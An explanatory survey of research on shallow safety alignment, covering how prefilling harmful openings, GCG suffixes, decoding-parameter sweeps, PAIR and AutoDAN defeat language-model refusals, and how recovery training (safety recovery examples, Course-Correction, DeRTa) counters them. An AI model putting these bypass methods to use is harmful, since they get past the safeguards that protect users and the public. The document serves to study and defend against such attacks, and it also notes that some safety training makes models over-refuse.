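# Backtracking and refusal at every position: how safety-trained language models recover from a harmful start

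## How models are trained to refuse, and why a harmful opening can defeat it

In large language model safety, recovery means returning to a safe answer after writing part of a harmful one. Chat models refuse most dangerous requests, and the first few words of an answer usually determine whether it is a refusal ("I cannot help with that") or compliance ("Sure, here is how"). Many models that start a harmful answer continue it. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several methods that let a model turn back later. Some train the model to stop and refuse at any point in the answer. Others use backtracking, in which the model emits a signal and the software running it deletes some or all of the earlier text from what the user receives. A rival approach only makes the opening refusal harder to bypass.

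The weakness behind all this work follows from the way a language model writes, and from the way developers train it to refuse.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the user's request $x$ and the prefix, which is the part of the answer that already exists, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. At position $t$, the prefix is $y_{<t}$, the tokens before that position, and the model's output is the distribution $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.

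The prefix in this loop does not have to come from the model. Anyone who controls the software can type the opening of the answer and have the model continue from there, which developers call prefilling. It has harmless uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a documentation page from 2025, recommended it for skipping preambles, forcing an answer into a data format such as JSON, and keeping a character consistent in role-play. If a programmer starts the answer with an opening bracket, the model will most likely continue in JSON because the answer already looks like JSON. In the same way, a harmful opening makes a harmful continuation more likely.

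### How developers train refusal

During pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The result, called a base model, continues text and has no firm habit of refusing. Developers then train it further, generally with a mixture of methods.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate example answers. For safety the examples pair a harmful request $x$ with a refusal $r$, and training lowers the loss

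$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_{t+1} \mid x, r_{\le t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The sum runs over every token of the refusal and adds a penalty that grows as the model's probability for that token shrinks. The model always predicts the next token of the refusal from the earlier tokens of the same refusal, a detail that matters later.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, here a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$ to the same request. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write its loss for a single pair as

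$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(r \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(h \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(h \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Each fraction compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to these changes in probability.

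Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. A scoring system gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. It can also come from an automatic judge or a simple rule, and *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests both. The judge, a classifier, gives 1 for a safe reply and 0 otherwise, but in a harmless conversation only a helpful reply earns 1, so the model cannot score well by refusing everything. In the other version, the model must declare "comply" or "refuse" before it replies, and a rule checks that word against whether the conversation is known to be harmful or harmless.

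As developers commonly apply them, all of these methods put the refusal at the very start of the answer. We call this first-token refusal training.

### Attack success rate and its judges

Researchers check whether the training worked by sending the model harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024; later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) uses HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions across 11 kinds of misuse, with GPT-4 judging whether each answer is safe. The paper reserves "ASR" for tests under attack and calls the same share the "harmfulness rate" when there is no attack.

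Nearly every figure in this literature comes from an automatic judge, because few people read thousands of harmful answers by hand, and judges differ. The crudest judge is a keyword search. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, looked for phrases such as "I cannot" in the 50 tokens after a harmful opening. That search misses a model that steers away from the harm in other words, and one that refuses at token 60. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, used a stricter method. They ran two judge models and took the lower score, so an answer counted as harmful only if both rated it substantially helpful to a wrongdoer. Ma and colleagues compared several judges on the same answers. The verdicts of every pair correlated positively but only moderately, and the judges disagreed on a substantial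 fraction of the answers. A gap of a few percentage points between two papers that used different judges therefore means very little.

Whether a paper counts successes per attempt or per request matters at least as much. Struppek and colleagues report one rate in which a request counts as a success if any of 115 attempts on it succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the single-attempt ASR would be 5% and the any-attempt ASR would be $1 - 0.95^{115}$, or 99.7%. Real attempts on one request are far from independent, so the true gap is smaller, but the counting method can still make the same model look nearly safe in one paper and very unsafe in another.

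### Shallow safety alignment

Qi and colleagues proposed that most safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over its first few output tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment, where "alignment" means making a model behave as its developers intend. By contrast, a model with deep safety alignment can return to a safe answer after a harmful opening. They compared two base models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, with their safety-trained chat versions.

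The chat models' refusals usually open with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues tested whether these phrases themselves prevent harmful answers, using the base models, which had received no safety training. They prefilled a refusal phrase, let the base model write the rest, and counted harmful answers.

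| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B, harmful answers | Gemma-7B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without safety training, the base Llama-2 model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When its responses were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, the same as for the safety-trained Gemma model answering freely. In the text that a base model learns from, people who write those words rarely go on to provide what they have just refused, so the most likely continuation is more refusal. The full phrase works better than "I apologize" alone, presumably because an apology can also introduce something other than a refusal.

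The experiment shows that training could make a model pass an ordinary safety test by teaching it only to open with a refusal phrase, leaving everything else unchanged. To find out whether real safety training does this, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned models with their base models token by token.

Their instrument was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

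$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Here $P$ is the aligned model's distribution over the next token, $Q$ is the base model's, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. As an example, a toy vocabulary might have just two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that continues the harmful answer. If at the first position the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and the base model gives 0.30 and 0.70, the divergence is about 1.09 (with natural logarithms). If twenty tokens into a harmful answer the aligned model gives 0.05 and 0.95 and the base model gives 0.04 and 0.96, the divergence is about 0.001, which means safety training has made almost no difference at that position.

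Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models on answers that were already harmful. They had a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions. They then gave both models the request and the first part of the harmful answer, and measured how much the models' next-token predictions diverged at each position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. A few words into a harmful answer, the aligned model was predicting roughly what the base model would.

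If that is right, an aligned model should fail once it is given a harmful opening, and Qi and colleagues found that it does. They prefilled the first tokens of each harmful answer and let the aligned model finish. With no prefilling, the attack success rate (ASR) was near zero. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase comes from the first five tokens, and the difference between 20 and 40 tokens is within the variation between runs. The 40-token rate is not far below the 68.6% that the Llama base model scored with no prefilling, though the comparison is loose because the base model was not given a harmful opening.

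KL divergence has since become a common measure of how deep alignment goes. *SHALLOWDEFEND* plots it for a model trained to state its decision before replying, and finds that the effect of training builds up over the model's short assessment, peaks around the stated decision and fades through the reply. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method that trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout the answer on safety data and very low on general data. KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved, but not whether the change made the model safer, so a model that had learned to write gibberish from token 30 onward would also score as deeply aligned. High divergence is a good sign only when ASR is also low, and Qi and colleagues use the two measures together.

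### Why training stops at the opening

The shortcut pays because of how probabilities multiply. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of everything else given that first token:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{first token}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{first token}).$$

Suppose that before safety training, a model begins its answer to a dangerous request compliantly half the time, and that 90% of the answers that begin this way become harmful. The chance of a harmful answer is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. If safety training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 0.001 but leaves the 90% unchanged, the chance of a harmful answer falls to $0.001 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$. The model will then look very safe to a tester who only sends the request.

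Then somebody prefills the compliant opening. The first factor is now 1, because the token is already there, and the chance of harm is 0.9. The trained model with this opening is twice as dangerous as the untrained one was without it, and all the improvement from 0.45 to 0.0009 has gone. Had training also brought the second factor down to, say, 0.02, the prefilled model would produce harm 2% of the time. Qi and colleagues give the extreme version, in which the first factor is 0 and the second is 1: the model never produces the harmful answer unaided and always produces it if helped past one token. The same split works at any depth $k$,

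$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_{\le k} \mid x) \times P(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

and deep safety alignment amounts to keeping the second factor low for every $k$, or at least up to a large one.

Ordinary training leaves the second factor alone partly because the training data has no examples of what to do after a harmful start. SFT examples come from people, or from models that write like people, and a person who means to refuse does not first write a paragraph of bomb-making instructions. A response that starts with "Step 1" and then switches to an apology is incoherent. Every prefix in the SFT loss above is therefore the beginning of a refusal, and the model gets no practice with harmful ones. Later work on training refusal at every position calls this imbalance refusal position bias. The most direct remedy is to deliberately write examples that switch from harmful text to a refusal.

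Reinforcement learning has the same problem because it draws on the model's own answers. It would penalise a harmful answer wherever the harm occurred, but only if the model wrote it. Once the model opens compliantly one time in a thousand, 10,000 practice answers to harmful requests include only about ten that can train what it does after a compliant opening. If the rate then falls to one in ten thousand, there is about one. Qi and colleagues point out that, in RLHF, a model that always refuses at once is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written later.

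DPO is a harder case to explain, because its pairs do include a harmful answer and the loss covers every token of that answer. But training can lower the loss substantially by changing only the first token. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, and the loss depends only on that total. Cutting the probability of the harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 lowers the total by about 6.2. Spreading the same reduction evenly over a 50-token answer would mean making each token about 12% less likely. Both changes have the same effect on the loss, and once the total has fallen far enough, there is little further pressure to change anything.

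Lyu and colleagues propose an explanation for why training would take the first of these routes. They start from what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken. They used 256 harmful instructions published by Qi and colleagues, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assigned to each successive token of these responses. For both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and leveled off much higher.

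That matters because a model learns little from tokens it already predicts. SFT pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to one minus its current probability, so a token at 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, while one at 0.95 gets 0.05. A base model gives "I" or "Sorry" a low probability at the start of an answer to a dangerous request, so training pushes hard on that token. By the time the answer reads "I apologize, but I cannot", the base model can already finish the sentence. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this. If, beyond some position, the base model gives every correct next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, then from that position on the sensitivity of its predictions to its weights is at most a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, and late tokens contribute correspondingly less to both the SFT and the DPO updates.

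The measured probabilities are around one half, which Lyu and colleagues reasonably describe as high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would do. They offer the measurements as a soft analogue of their assumption and do not claim to have verified it. But at a probability of one half, $\epsilon$ is also 0.5, which makes the theorem's bound too loose to rule anything out. The push on a token at 0.5 is still half its maximum. The measurements therefore support a weaker statement, that training acts harder on the opening than on what follows. The theorem also describes only the first steps of training, since it holds for the base model's weights before training has changed them.

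Lyu and colleagues' argument that training updates are weaker on later tokens probably matters most for DPO. In SFT on refusals, stronger updates on later tokens would make the model better at finishing refusals, which it can already do. They would teach it nothing about harmful prefixes, because no example contains one. DPO's training data does contain harmful prefixes, so something like this argument is needed to explain why training makes so little use of them.

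*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that SFT, RLHF and DPO all give early tokens a stronger training signal, both because an early token influences every later prediction while a late one contributes only to its own, and because the signal from late tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. This would apply to a recipe or a poem as much as to a refusal, so it is a less specific explanation than one based on how predictable refusals are, though both could easily contribute.

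Fine-tuning can also undo safety training at the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples changes the first few tokens most, which motivates attempts to protect those tokens directly.

### Current models

Llama-2 and Gemma-7B are old, but newer models with downloadable weights are also vulnerable to harmful openings. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave a range of models harmful openings of increasing length and recorded how often each refused. On AdvBench, another standard set of harmful requests, a 25-token opening cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released that year. With a 500-token opening, Google's Gemma 2 (the 9-billion-parameter chat version) refused 0.4% of the time on AdvBench and between 0% and 1.3% of the time on three other benchmarks. These are the keyword-based refusal rates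 described above, so they somewhat understate safe behaviour, but the drop is too large for missed phrasings to explain.

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues found that all 50 open-weight models they tested, from six providers, were susceptible to prefilling. Larger models generally resisted it no better than smaller ones. gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted it somewhat better than the others.

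Zhang and colleagues also tested a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which they regard as deeply aligned. It withstood short harmful openings far better than the open models, but its refusal rate fell below 25% once the opening reached 100 tokens. This suggests that deeper alignment can help a model withstand longer harmful openings without making it immune to them.

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has a section on susceptibility to prefilling and to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, Anthropic reports better overall resistance to misuse than in Sonnet 4.6, but with "minor regressions in prefill and harmful-system-prompt susceptibility". Evidently, after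 another year of work on misuse, better resistance overall still did not ensure better resistance to prefilling.

Anthropic has stopped accepting prefilled answers from customers, although its documentation quoted earlier presented prefilling as a selling point. By April 2026, the software company Agno was telling its users in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling, whichever cloud service hosts them. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a customer of the data platform Databricks who posts as cormierjohn quotes the error returned for Claude Opus 4.7: "The conversation must end with a user message." Other companies have kept the feature. Struppek and colleagues write that several providers' interfaces support it, but do not name the providers. Anyone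 who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers, because they control the loop that picks the tokens.

Disabling prefilling stops people from using it but doesn't change the model. A harmful opening can still arise without it, because sampling occasionally picks an unlikely token and a sufficiently persuasive request can make a compliant opening likely. In either case, the same second factor applies. Anthropic therefore still has reason to test susceptibility to prefilling in models that no longer accept it, and researchers use prefilling as their standard test of recovery for the same reason.

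Prefilling has become a weaker test as models have advanced, because it assumes that a model treats an opening someone else wrote as it would treat its own. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that this assumption no longer holds reliably. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly flagged between 9% and 35% of prefilled passages that went against its preferences, and it never flagged a passage it had written itself. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning anything wrong. They flagged text mainly because of its style and reverted mainly because it conflicted with their preferences. A harmful opening written by another model, such as the GPT-3.5 answers in the original experiments, can differ from the tested model's style and conflict with its preferences. A capable model might therefore recover from it more readily than from a harmful opening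 of its own, and its attack success rate under prefilling would then make it look safer than it is.

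## Training on refusals that follow a harmful opening

If models fail after a harmful opening because their training data contains no such openings, the obvious remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues did this in the paper that described shallow safety alignment. Their safety recovery examples are training texts that begin as a harmful answer and switch to a refusal. In one, the user asks how to build a bomb, and the answer reads "Step 1: Gather phosphorus I cannot fulfill your request."

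### How safety recovery examples work

Each training example comes from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training program picks a number $k$, gives the model $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of $h$, and trains it to continue with $r$. Half the time $k$ is 0, which makes an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise, $k$ is drawn uniformly from 1 to 100.

Qi and colleagues used only 256 triples. They took most of the requests from an existing collection of prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and made sure that none appeared in their test sets. They generated the refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model they later trained, and the harmful answers with a copy of that model whose safeguards they had removed by fine-tuning.

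Training on refusals alone could teach a model to refuse everything. To prevent that, they mixed in harmless requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, with answers written by the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. These examples hold the model to its earlier behaviour on ordinary requests. The full loss is

$$L = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

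where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples, $x'$ is a harmless request and $y'$ is its answer. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2, so safety examples make up a fifth of the total. In practice, each training batch had 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones. Ten passes through the triples amount to 160 updates of the model's weights. Over those updates the model saw about 1,280 refusals after a harmful opening, or roughly 13 for each value of $k$, which is very little data.

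The harmful tokens in $p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$ are only context, so the loss contains no term for predicting them. If they were targets too, each example would also train the model to write the start of a harmful answer. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers as targets, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

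The loss makes the harmful continuation less likely without a term that directly penalises it. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making "I" (as in "I cannot") more likely after "Gather phosphorus" makes the next harmful word less likely. First-token refusal training doesn't target this probability of continuing harmfully after a harmful start. The harmless examples train the model not to break off harmless answers, since the correct next token at any point in one is more of that answer.

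### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

Qi and colleagues compared the original model with the retrained one under three kinds of attack. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Attack | Original model, ASR | Retrained model, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
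| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Decoding parameters, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding parameters, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Training had its clearest effect on prefilling attacks, reducing their success rate by more than nine-tenths at every prefill length. Deep into harmful answers, the model's predictions also differed much more from the base model's than they had before retraining, as one would expect if the alignment had become deeper.

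In the decoding-parameter attack, the attacker keeps the request the same but changes how the software samples tokens. Qi and colleagues tried 20 temperatures, which control how random the sampling is, as well as 9 values of top-k and 20 of top-p, two settings that exclude unlikely tokens. They kept the most harmful answer to each request. Unlike in prefilling, the model writes any harmful opening itself, so the large drop in ASR is some evidence that the training does more than help the model reject text that someone else wrote.

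This result does not prove that the model recovers from its own harmful openings. Half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals with $k = 0$, so the training may also have made harmful openings rarer, and ASR alone cannot distinguish the two effects. The right comparison would be a model trained on the same 256 refusals with $k$ fixed at 0. The ambiguity hardly matters for prefilling attacks, because the attacker supplies the opening.

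The training seems to make the model only slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness and is a weak test of over-refusal on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the mistake one would expect from a model with new refusal habits.

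### Why suffix attacks still work

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) automatically searches for a suffix to add to a harmful request that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its response with an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is". If the suffix only produced that opening, a model that recovers well from harmful openings should withstand the attack.

If the suffix made the retrained model open compliantly every time, and the model then recovered as well as it does under prefilling, at most about 4.5% of its answers would be harmful, the worst prefilling result in the table. The actual figure on HEx-PHI was 18.4%, so by this rough estimate, harm must follow a compliant opening at least four times as often when the suffix is present. Qi and colleagues also gave the model its safety instructions during the GCG test but not during prefilling, which makes the gap harder to explain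 away.

One likely reason is that the suffix stays in the context for the whole answer, so it can still influence the model at the point where the model would otherwise start refusing. In the training examples, the harmful opening always follows a plainly worded request, so the model is never trained to recover while such a suffix is present. The openings may also differ, because the training prefixes are pieces of actual harmful answers, while "Sure, here is" only introduces an answer and contains nothing harmful yet.

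GCG is also a tougher test than prefilling because it adapts to the model. Qi and colleagues optimised a new suffix against each model, including the retrained one, for 500 steps. They ran the search ten times per model and reported the average of the three most successful runs. The prefilled openings were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for ones that the retrained model handles badly. The very low prefilling figures therefore don't measure how well the model resists openings chosen to defeat it.

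The model generalised beyond the 256 refusals it was trained on, since it recovered on new requests and ASR fell under attacks that were not in its training. But what it learned still depends partly on the conditions of that training.

### What the experiment leaves open

Llama-2-7B-Chat had already been through Meta's safety training. Meta has not published the data or the full procedure, so Qi and colleagues could only add their examples afterwards, which they describe as "inherently sub-optimal". Starting with a safety-trained model may also have made the task easier. The model could already write good refusals, and the examples used its own, so it only had to learn to start them after a harmful opening. It is unclear whether a few hundred triples would do the same for a base model, or whether the effect would last through the rest of a developer's training. The effect survives further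 fine-tuning on harmless data fairly well, but not fine-tuning on harmful data.

The test openings also resemble the training openings. Both came from models whose safeguards the researchers had removed with the same family of fine-tuning attacks, and both are direct, fluent answers to direct questions. The requests are different, and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the test answers, while Llama wrote the training ones. A harmful opening written as a story, as a computer program or in another language would be a much harder test of the training.

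The harmful openings used in training are at most 100 tokens long ($k = 100$), perhaps 75 words, and those in the prefilling test are at most 40. ASR rose from 2.8% with 5 prefilled tokens to 4.5% with 40. The rise is small, but we can't tell from these results whether it continues past 100 tokens. Other models have failed badly at 500 tokens, and many harmful answers become useful to a wrongdoer only after a long and fairly innocuous introduction.

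### Teaching recovery with preference pairs

At about the same time, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, used DPO to teach models to steer away from harmful content they had begun to write. The researchers call this ability "course-correction" and trained it using pairs of better and worse answers.

They started with 50,000 harmful requests and harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. For each one they assembled six answers and ranked them:

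1. a refusal from the start;
2. four answers that begin harmfully and turn back about one, two, three and four fifths of the way through, with the earliest correction ranked highest;
3. the complete harmful answer.

To make the corrected answers, the researchers cut off each harmful answer at a punctuation mark and added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide". They chose the phrase at random from a list of 16 so that the model being trained would not just memorize one. Llama-2-7B-Chat then wrote the rest of the answer. The results read more naturally than answers that break off mid-sentence. Three of the researchers checked 200 corrected answers and judged 98% to be real corrections.

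Six ranked answers give 15 pairs, so the dataset has 750,000 pairs in all. In ten of the 15, both answers begin with the same harmful text, and this changes what DPO can do. Call the shared text $s$, the better answer's ending $a$ and the worse answer's ending $b$. The probability of $s$ contributes equally to both answers and cancels, which leaves

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(a \mid x, s)}{p_{\text{base}}(a \mid x, s)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(b \mid x, s)}{p_{\text{base}}(b \mid x, s)}\right]\right).$$

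As in safety recovery examples, the harmful opening becomes context. In ordinary DPO, a model can lower the loss by changing only the first token of its answer. The cancellation also prevents this, because both answers now start with the same token and changing its probability has no effect on the loss. Training has to change the model's predictions from the point where the answers diverge. The other five pairs compare the immediate refusal with everything else, so they still reward a safe opening.

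The ranking gives late corrections little direct encouragement, because an answer that switches to a refusal four fifths of the way through ranks above only the complete harmful answer and below the other four. This may not matter much in practice. Xu and colleagues found, using 20 harmful requests, that words such as "sorry" and "cannot" became more likely after harmful openings of various lengths, most noticeably beyond 30 tokens.

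### What the preference training achieved

To measure recovery, Xu and colleagues built a test from 500 further requests in the same dataset. They prefilled between 10 and 80 tokens of a harmful answer, sampled 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens each, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model corrected itself. The score is the share of continuations in which it does, averaged over the prefill lengths, so a higher score is better.

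Ten open-weight models without this training scored from 10.3% (the smallest Qwen2 model) to 96.3% (Llama-3-Instruct 8B). Size did not predict the score. Qwen2 7B scored 85.5%, but the 72-billion-parameter version scored 18.2%.

These scores overstate how well some models recover, because they count a warning such as "this is illegal" as a correction even when it follows a full set of harmful instructions. Xu and colleagues found that after a 10-token opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat corrected itself in 65.6% of cases, and in 52.4% it did so before completing the harmful answer. After an 80-token opening, it corrected itself in 71.4% of cases, but it did so before completing the answer in only 3.2%. Some of the harmful answers were only a little longer than 80 tokens, so the model had little left to interrupt.

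They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2 7B on the preference pairs.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after | Qwen2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average correction rate | 61.6% → 83.5% | 85.5% → 86.9% |
| ASR, GCG | 71.0% → 38.6% | 66.7% → 46.0% |
| ASR, PAIR | 10% → 8% | 26% → 25% |
| ASR, AutoDAN | 54% → 52% | 98% → 97% |
| ASR, CipherChat | 75% → 50% | 50% → 25% |

Llama's correction rate rose by about 22 points, while Qwen2's started high and rose little. The improvement could be smaller on unfamiliar harmful text because the training and test examples come from the same dataset. The average also does not show how many of the new corrections came in time. The GCG results cannot be compared with those of Qi and colleagues because Xu and colleagues ran the search for only 100 steps.

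The attacks whose effectiveness barely changed are more informative. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, often as a plausible scenario, until it works. AutoDAN evolves long prompts that assign the model a role in which the usual rules do not apply. Qwen2 corrected itself about 87% of the time after a harmful opening to a plain request, but AutoDAN succeeded against it 97% of the time. Recovery after a prefilled opening is evidently a poor predictor of what a model will do when the request itself gives it a reason to continue. This fits the GCG result for safety recovery examples, where the model also recovered much less well once the request contained adversarial text. CipherChat, which writes requests in cipher, did become less effective, but all four of its figures are multiples of 25%, which suggests a very small test.

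Xu and colleagues report that general performance declined by less than 1%, which holds for most but not all of their benchmarks. Llama's score fell by 1.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation and is scored out of 10, Qwen2's score fell from 8.41 to 7.95, while Llama's rose from 6.27 to 6.93. Over-refusal is worth testing for, but none of these benchmarks is designed to detect it. *Suan* (2026), which proposes a replacement for DPO in safety training, finds that standard methods in the DPO family frequently make models over-refuse and become less useful.

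Later work applies the same idea to the reasoning that some models write before they answer. *SAFER* (2025) includes preferred examples in which the model first misjudges whether a request is safe and then corrects itself. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts half of its training examples with deliberately misleading reasoning.

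## Training refusal at every position of a harmful answer

A safety recovery example shows the model one point at which to abandon a harmful answer. Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa) uses the same kind of data but trains the model to be able to stop at any token. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) described it in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, and developed it at about the same time as Qi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues developed their methods. DeRTa was motivated by where refusals occur in the training data.

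### Refusal position bias

Yuan and colleagues sent 800 attack requests to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model from Meta, and noted where refusal words such as "sorry" appeared in its answers. They appeared within the first five tokens of 478 answers and later in 2. The 70-billion-parameter version gave almost the same result, with 441 early refusals and 2 late ones. So when the smaller model did not refuse at once, it almost never refused later (2 of 322 answers, or 0.6%), though some of the other 320 answers may have been harmless for other reasons.

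Yuan and colleagues blame refusal position bias, their term for the fact that refusals in ordinary safety data nearly always come in the first few tokens of the answer. The model therefore has to decide from the request alone whether to refuse, and an attacker can write a request whose purpose is not obvious. In CodeAttack, one of the attacks they used, the harm becomes apparent only as the answer takes shape. The model also isn't trained to refuse later in an answer, so it may learn to refuse only at the start.

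Qi and colleagues wanted late refusal as a backup for when an attacker gets past the opening refusal. Late refusal can also be better informed than early refusal, because the model can base its decision on part of the answer as well as the request.

### The two parts of the loss

Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$ that is $|h|$ tokens long. The loss is

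$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,r,h),\,k}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,h)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log p_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})\Big].$$

The part before the second minus sign trains the model to refuse fully after a harmful prefix. It works like the loss for safety recovery examples, except that $k$ can fall anywhere from 0 to the end of the harmful answer.

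The rest of the training is Reinforced Transition Optimization (RTO), which trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful answer. As in the other part, the harmful tokens are only context.

Suppose the harmful answer has six tokens, A to F, and $k$ is 3. The two parts train the model as follows.

| Harmful text so far | Harmful-prefix part trains | RTO trains |
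|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | "sorry" |
| A | nothing | "sorry" |
| A B | nothing | "sorry" |
| A B C | the full refusal | "sorry" |
| A B C D | nothing | "sorry" |
| A B C D E | nothing | "sorry" |

The harmful-prefix part supplies one transition, while RTO supplies six. For a 200-token answer, RTO would supply 200. The extra targets add little computation because a language model makes predictions at every position of a training text in a single pass.

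RTO trains only the first word of the refusal. The harmful-prefix part of the training teaches the model to write the rest, though it may not need much help with that, since even base models tend to continue an apology with a refusal.

The updates from RTO should also be strong, since fine-tuning produces the strongest updates for unexpected tokens. In the middle of a fluent harmful answer, "sorry" is a very unlikely next word, so at first the updates are close to their maximum strength at almost every position. RTO does not correct the weaker signal at later positions that *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* describes, but it does add a training target at those positions.

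A later method, W-DOOR, trains on whole refusals but gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for switching from a harmful answer to a refusal, such as "Sorry" (*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, 2025). It calculates the weights from token-level rewards.

### How Yuan and colleagues tested it

The safety data came from 3,000 harmful instructions in BeaverTails, a public dataset. The researchers generated the refusals with GPT-3.5-Turbo and the harmful answers with a copy of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned to be harmful. They used another 60,000 ordinary instructions and answers to train the models to be helpful.

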